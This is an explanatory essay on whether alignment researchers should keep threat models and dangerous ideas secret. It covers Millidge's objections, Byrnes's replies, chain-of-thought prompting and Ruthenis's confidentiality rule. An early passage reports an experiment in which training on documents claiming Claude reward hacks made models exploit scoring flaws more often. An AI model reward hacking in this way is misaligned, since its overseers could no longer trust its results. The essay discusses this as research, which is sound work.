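A newer argument for secrecy concerns threat models, which are descriptions of how AI might misbehave. Companies train language models on text from the public web, so a later AI system may learn from a published threat model. Wentworth's reliance on obscurity doesn't help here, because the software that collects training text can pick up posts that nobody reads. Commenters on his proposal had already discussed this in 2022. One thought alignment writing in the training data would mostly do good by making AI better at alignment research, although it might also teach AI to deceive. Another expected little effect, because a system able to take over the world could think of the same ideas itself.

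In January 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an experiment in which they trained models of five sizes on artificial documents. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. One set of documents asserted that Claude often reward hacks, and another that it never does. Neither set showed the models how to cheat. In the largest model, the first set roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking compared with the baseline. The share of that model's written reasoning that was about seeking reward rose from under 1% to several per cent.

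One writer who drew attention to the result considered whether researchers should stop discussing new threat models in public and tell only the people best placed to act on them. Researchers outside the main organisations would then not know about the risks that the leading groups take most seriously, and the leading groups would lose the corrections and information that public discussion brings.

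Some of the experiment's results are also reassuring. The first set of documents contained about 112 million words. Most of the effect appeared after roughly 40% of them, but even that is far more than a few people could write about one threat. Anthropic's standard training in being helpful, honest and harmless removed the whole increase, within the margin of error. The documents asserting good behaviour reduced reward hacking, so some public writing about AI may make it safer.

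The writer concluded that most threat models could stay public, but recommended keeping private any that had never been published, that only a specialist would notice, or that would be especially horrific if they came true. A reader suggested showing some forum posts only to logged-in users as a compromise.

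## Objections to secrecy in alignment research, and the replies

In August 2023, Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had worked at Conjecture, published an essay arguing broadly against secrecy in alignment research. He wrote that he had entered the field fairly convinced that dangerous ideas should stay secret, but had changed his mind after seeing what happened when people tried to keep them secret. On 22 December, three days after Ruthenis proposed his rule, a user called Noosphere89 linked to the essay on LessWrong, where it drew 43 comments.

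Millidge accepted some secrecy. He agreed that someone who stumbles on a technique that makes training a hundred times faster should generally keep it to themselves. One commenter objected that the forum post's title presented the essay as an attack on the concept of an infohazard, when Millidge was only attacking its overuse. Noosphere89 changed the title.

### Why claims of danger multiply

Millidge argues mainly that researchers have an incentive to say their ideas are too dangerous to share. Saying so implies that they think of powerful things and are too responsible to exploit them, both of which raise their status. Nobody can check a secret idea, so they lose nothing if it is worthless. Millidge compares this to a market without short selling (betting that a price will fall), where enthusiasts can push the price up but doubters can't push it down. He expects even honest people to claim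 danger too often, because they never find out which of their earlier worries were mistaken.

People who decide that an idea is dangerous also have little reason to search the literature for it, because the search is tedious and they don't intend to pursue the idea. Millidge says that he often heard people call an idea extremely dangerous, then learned what it was and found that it had been in print for years, with mixed results. An apparent gap in the literature is weak evidence that an idea is new, because failures are hard to publish. He thinks many such gaps exist because doctoral students tried the obvious thing, failed and moved on.

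This is one person's testimony, and he gives no examples. His sample is probably also biased, since the people most worried about their ideas would have been the least likely to tell him. But the incentive he describes doesn't depend on the sample.

Caution does not raise a researcher's status everywhere, however. In an interview about Conjecture, Leahy said that he wanted staff to be able to ask for secrecy without any social penalty. He had heard that safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind wanted to withhold its Chinchilla paper, on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, and that colleagues who wanted to publish it had strongly objected. A commenter on Millidge's essay suggested calling exfohazards "trade secrets" when talking to sceptical outsiders, who might otherwise think the speaker was claiming undeserved importance. Millidge's experience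 came partly from Conjecture, which had set out to remove the social penalty for requesting secrecy, so he may have seen more unnecessary requests than he would have elsewhere.

### Four conditions for keeping an idea secret

Millidge would accept a claim that an idea is dangerous only if there is strong empirical evidence that it:

1. advances AI capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference;
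2. works on real machine-learning systems at scale;
3. is not already reasonably well known among machine-learning researchers;
4. has no implications for safety, and so is purely a capabilities idea.

Hardly anything an alignment researcher discovers would meet the fourth condition, because the researcher was usually looking for something useful to safety.

Steven Byrnes thought the conditions might have been an improvement where Millidge worked, but he objected to them as a general standard. He expects the most powerful AI to need ideas quite unlike today's. If so, judging a new idea by its results on existing systems is like judging early rocketry in a world that already has modern aircraft. The first rockets would fly worse than aeroplanes, and for a long time they would not fly at all because nobody had invented the fuel. Inventing it would be important progress but would not improve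 any aeroplane. Byrnes considers the work of obscure theoretical neuroscientists the most dangerous AI research in the world. Their models do nothing impressive, but a full understanding of the brain would tell people how to build an AI that transforms the world.

The second condition also requires someone to make the idea work before anyone may ask for silence. Doing so takes computing power and often colleagues, and success produces the kind of demonstration that Wentworth thought would make an idea spread. Millidge reasonably replies that people cannot judge ideas just by hearing them. Many clever proposals in machine learning have failed, and some of the most successful sounded stupid or impractical to almost everyone at first.

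Instead of the fourth condition, Byrnes would ask whether capabilities researchers are likely to find the idea and publish it anyway before AI becomes transformative. If they are, the author may as well wait and work on something else. Alignment researchers will still get the idea later, and the author will not have sped up capabilities research. If the idea is wrong, the author has saved some time. The decision is harder when nobody else would find the idea, because withholding it might deprive alignment research of it permanently.

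Another commenter wanted authors to compare how many months their silence would delay capabilities research with how many months the necessary precautions would delay alignment research. This commenter estimated that capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers by a factor of ten to a hundred. With that many people working on capabilities, one person's silence usually causes little delay.

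Byrnes also thought the speaker matters as much as the idea. People constantly claim to know what the next breakthrough will be, and nobody listens, even if one of them is right. The same claim could do real harm if a leader of the field made it in a conference keynote, or if someone published it with code that others could run immediately.

### Lone geniuses and compact ideas

Millidge also blames secrecy on a "great man" theory of science, in which a single genius solves the whole problem. He accepts that some researchers contribute vastly more than others, but argues that fields advance because many people build on one another's work. He thinks alignment will need theory, software for monitoring and testing AI systems, and regulation agreed between countries. He argues that a circle of trusted insiders, such as Conjecture and Leake relied on, would be overwhelmed with requests to assess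 ideas and would be unlikely to produce most of the important insights itself. Millidge points out that Einstein was a patent clerk in Switzerland and could have discovered nothing if the professors at a few elite universities had circulated theoretical physics only among themselves.

A commenter replied that the theory is roughly right about ideas, though wrong about people. Quantum mechanics, general relativity and the training of very deep neural networks each grew from a few compact ideas. Working out the consequences took far more labour, but many people could share it once the central idea existed. On this view, an exfohazard is a compact, hard-to-find idea that would let thousands of ordinary researchers improve AI through routine work, and whoever finds it need not be a genius. The response was that routine work matters more than theorists like to think. Deep learning succeeded largely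 because developers added computing power and data, well before any theory explained why this worked. Its success surprised many people on LessWrong who had expected progress to come from logic and proofs.

Someone else used Millidge's argument to support secrecy. If progress needs a multitude, a small group can do little with a dangerous idea, so the idea is safest with them. But a small group can also do little alignment research with it, so the choice depends on whether publication would help capabilities or alignment more. Opponents of publication expected it to help capabilities more, as Leake later did, and pointed out that alignment research has to catch up with capabilities, which speeding up both doesn't achieve. A defender of openness expected companies to do more good alignment work than LessWrong would, because an AI that nobody can control is a poor product. Opponents replied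 that companies will try to make their systems safe while also cutting costs and racing one another, and may fail.

One commenter argued that alignment doesn't resemble a scientific field. A field tries to learn everything about a subject, whereas solving alignment would be a single, very difficult engineering project that needs only the useful facts. Small groups do complete large projects, such as compilers and game engines, without publishing as they go. If the commenter is right, Millidge's history of science is a poor guide to alignment. However, developers can test a compiler by running it, and alignment researchers may not be able to test a solution so easily.

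Much of the thread was about how soon someone else would have made Claude Shannon's discoveries. Shannon founded information theory in the 1940s at Bell Labs, an American telephone company's research laboratory. One side argued that nobody else was close to his central idea, that a single number, measured in bits, describes how much any channel can carry, whatever kind of message the channel was built for. By contrast, the inventors of the transistor, also at Bell Labs, had worried that a university group would beat them to it. The other side doubted that Shannon had made practical technology arrive much sooner, because engineers needed efficient ways to correct transmission errors once digital computers arrived and could have worked out a scheme by hand. The first side replied that Richard Hamming, who did work one out, shared an office with Shannon.

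Two participants did agree on what separates the cases. Many people could see that the transistor was a problem worth solving, but hardly anyone realised there was a problem for information theory to solve. Hiding an answer may therefore gain only months if everyone is already asking the question, but hiding a question nobody has thought of could gain years. Yet even with the historical record, the participants could not settle how much later information theory would have arrived without Shannon. A listener who has just heard a new idea has much less evidence for estimating when someone else would have thought of it.

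### Chain-of-thought prompting and a withdrawn recommendation

When a reader of the forum post asked for examples of ideas that had once seemed too dangerous to share, someone offered chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This commenter said they had heard secondhand that people at Conjecture thought of the technique and decided it was dangerous, shortly before other researchers described it in public. Before Conjecture, Leahy led EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds and releases open language models. He said from first-hand knowledge that EleutherAI had made at least two capability advances before anyone else and kept them secret, and that one was chain-of-thought prompting, which it later published.

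The claim to have been first may be wrong. Virtual Uncle's polemical blog post *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google’s Research Team Did* credits anonymous users of the message board 4chan with noticing, in July 2020, that a text game running on the language model GPT-3 did better at mathematics and logic if its characters talked through each step. The trick then spread to Twitter, Reddit and LessWrong before Google researchers published their paper on it in January 2022.

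If those dates are even roughly right, secrecy achieved very little, as Millidge would have predicted. But the technique works well, so the people who kept it secret were right to think it powerful. It also arguably fails Millidge's fourth condition, since a model that writes out its steps gives people something to inspect. The answer to Byrnes's question would have favoured waiting, because others were about to publish the idea and alignment researchers lost little by the delay.

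The other case concerns a researcher who came to think they had been too cautious. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* urged people who work on aligning existing kinds of AI to consider, before publishing, whether their results would help capabilities more than alignment, and whether a partly successful technique might lead to suffering on a vast scale. The post accused researchers of inconsistency for telling themselves that an idea could matter for alignment while they develop it, and then, when they want to publish it, that it is probably not good enough to do harm.

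To weigh the harm, the post adapted a model by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He guessed that safety researchers make up between 1% and 10% of all AI researchers, and that they speed up capabilities about a tenth as much as they would by working on them directly. He also guessed that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. Multiplied together, these guesses imply that safety research does 1% to 10% as much harm as good. Christiano's estimate covered the whole field, but the post proposed that authors make one for each publication, while admitting that hard numbers were "essentially impossible to conjure".

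Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, replied that newcomers who doubt their own ideas are usually right. He wrote that early ideas are very likely to be wrong, and that people improve by being wrong repeatedly. He added that newcomers tend to exaggerate the harm that publishing could do, and that this anxiety makes them more likely to leave the field. A commenter who believed that alignment research had already done major damage by accelerating capabilities agreed with him, and was far more worried about people who had spent years in the field and were making progress.

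The post's writer answered that publishing something dangerous is irreversible, and that newcomers could at least show their work to someone experienced first. Others replied that having to seek approval would discourage people from publishing. They also argued that irreversibility matters only when the harm is large, since almost any comment on the internet is irreversible.

The writer later added a note saying that they no longer strongly supported the post. They accepted Nanda's criticism and said they had been too new to judge how dangerous research was. They added that their determination never to advance capabilities even slightly had held back their own progress, though they still thought researchers should not publish blatant capability advances. This is a single case, but it fits Millidge's account well, because the writer had stated the worry in public, where more experienced people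 could correct it.

### How far the objections apply to Ruthenis's rule

Millidge wrote four months before Ruthenis, mainly about people who keep their own ideas secret. Applying his objections to Ruthenis's rule about repeating other people's ideas therefore takes interpretation, and some of them apply much better than others.

Millidge's complaint about missing feedback partly supports the rule, because the rule makes it safer to consult a sceptic. If the sceptic knows the machine-learning literature and recognises the idea as an old one, as Millidge says he often did, the teller learns this at once and the escape clause leaves the sceptic free to discuss it. The rule would also have made asking safer, though no less embarrassing, for the newcomer who wanted an experienced opinion before publishing. But if experts often misjudge ideas they have only heard about, a private conversation cannot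 replace an experiment.

The rule prevents listeners from refuting an idea publicly, which is the main example in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* of what a listener must not do. They can criticize the idea to the teller, but not to other people who have made the same mistake. Suppose a listener first hears an idea from the teller, looks it up afterward and finds that somebody tried it in 2017 and failed. Under the dated version of the rule, the listener can tell the teller, but nobody else until they would have come across the failure anyway.

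A listener could still say publicly that a colleague's secret idea had not impressed them, without revealing anything about it. Ruthenis requested this kind of verdict on his research agenda. Such verdicts would offer a way to bet against an idea in Millidge's market, but a weak one, because a critic who cannot give reasons is easy to ignore.

A researcher who adopts the rule also agrees in advance to keep secrets without knowing what they will contain. The commenter who first objected to the rule was willing to keep a secret if asked, but Ruthenis requires silence whenever the teller has expressed a fear, even if the teller didn't ask for it. If the rule became a general norm, colleagues would expect the same of people who had never adopted it. The burden is heaviest for researchers already working on a neighbouring problem. They may later reach the idea independently and be entitled to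 publish it, but will find this hard to prove without dated notes. Some would reasonably prefer not to listen, and the teller would lose the critics best able to help.

Millidge complains that people who raise false alarms face no penalty. Under Ruthenis's rule, a false alarm would also stop listeners from repeating a harmless idea. Millidge's four conditions make more sense as a check for tellers to make before attaching a warning. Applying the rule only to ideas that met the conditions would not solve the problem, because listeners would have to decide which ideas met them, and the rule exists to stop listeners from acting on such judgements.

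Deliberate abuse is harder to prevent. Millidge warns that leaders can use claims of danger to justify orders they will not explain and to stop staff from sharing what they know with each other. A manager could tell five employees separately about a troubling decision and call the details exfohazardous each time. None of the five could safely raise it with the others, who might not know about it. The rule lets the teller judge what is dangerous and makes no exception for a listener who suspects bad faith.

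A rule that makes it safer to share ideas in confidence could also lead more researchers to do so. Those who would otherwise have told nobody will get useful criticism. But a researcher who would have published without the rule may instead tell only a few discreet colleagues, and never hear from a stranger who could have spotted the mistake.
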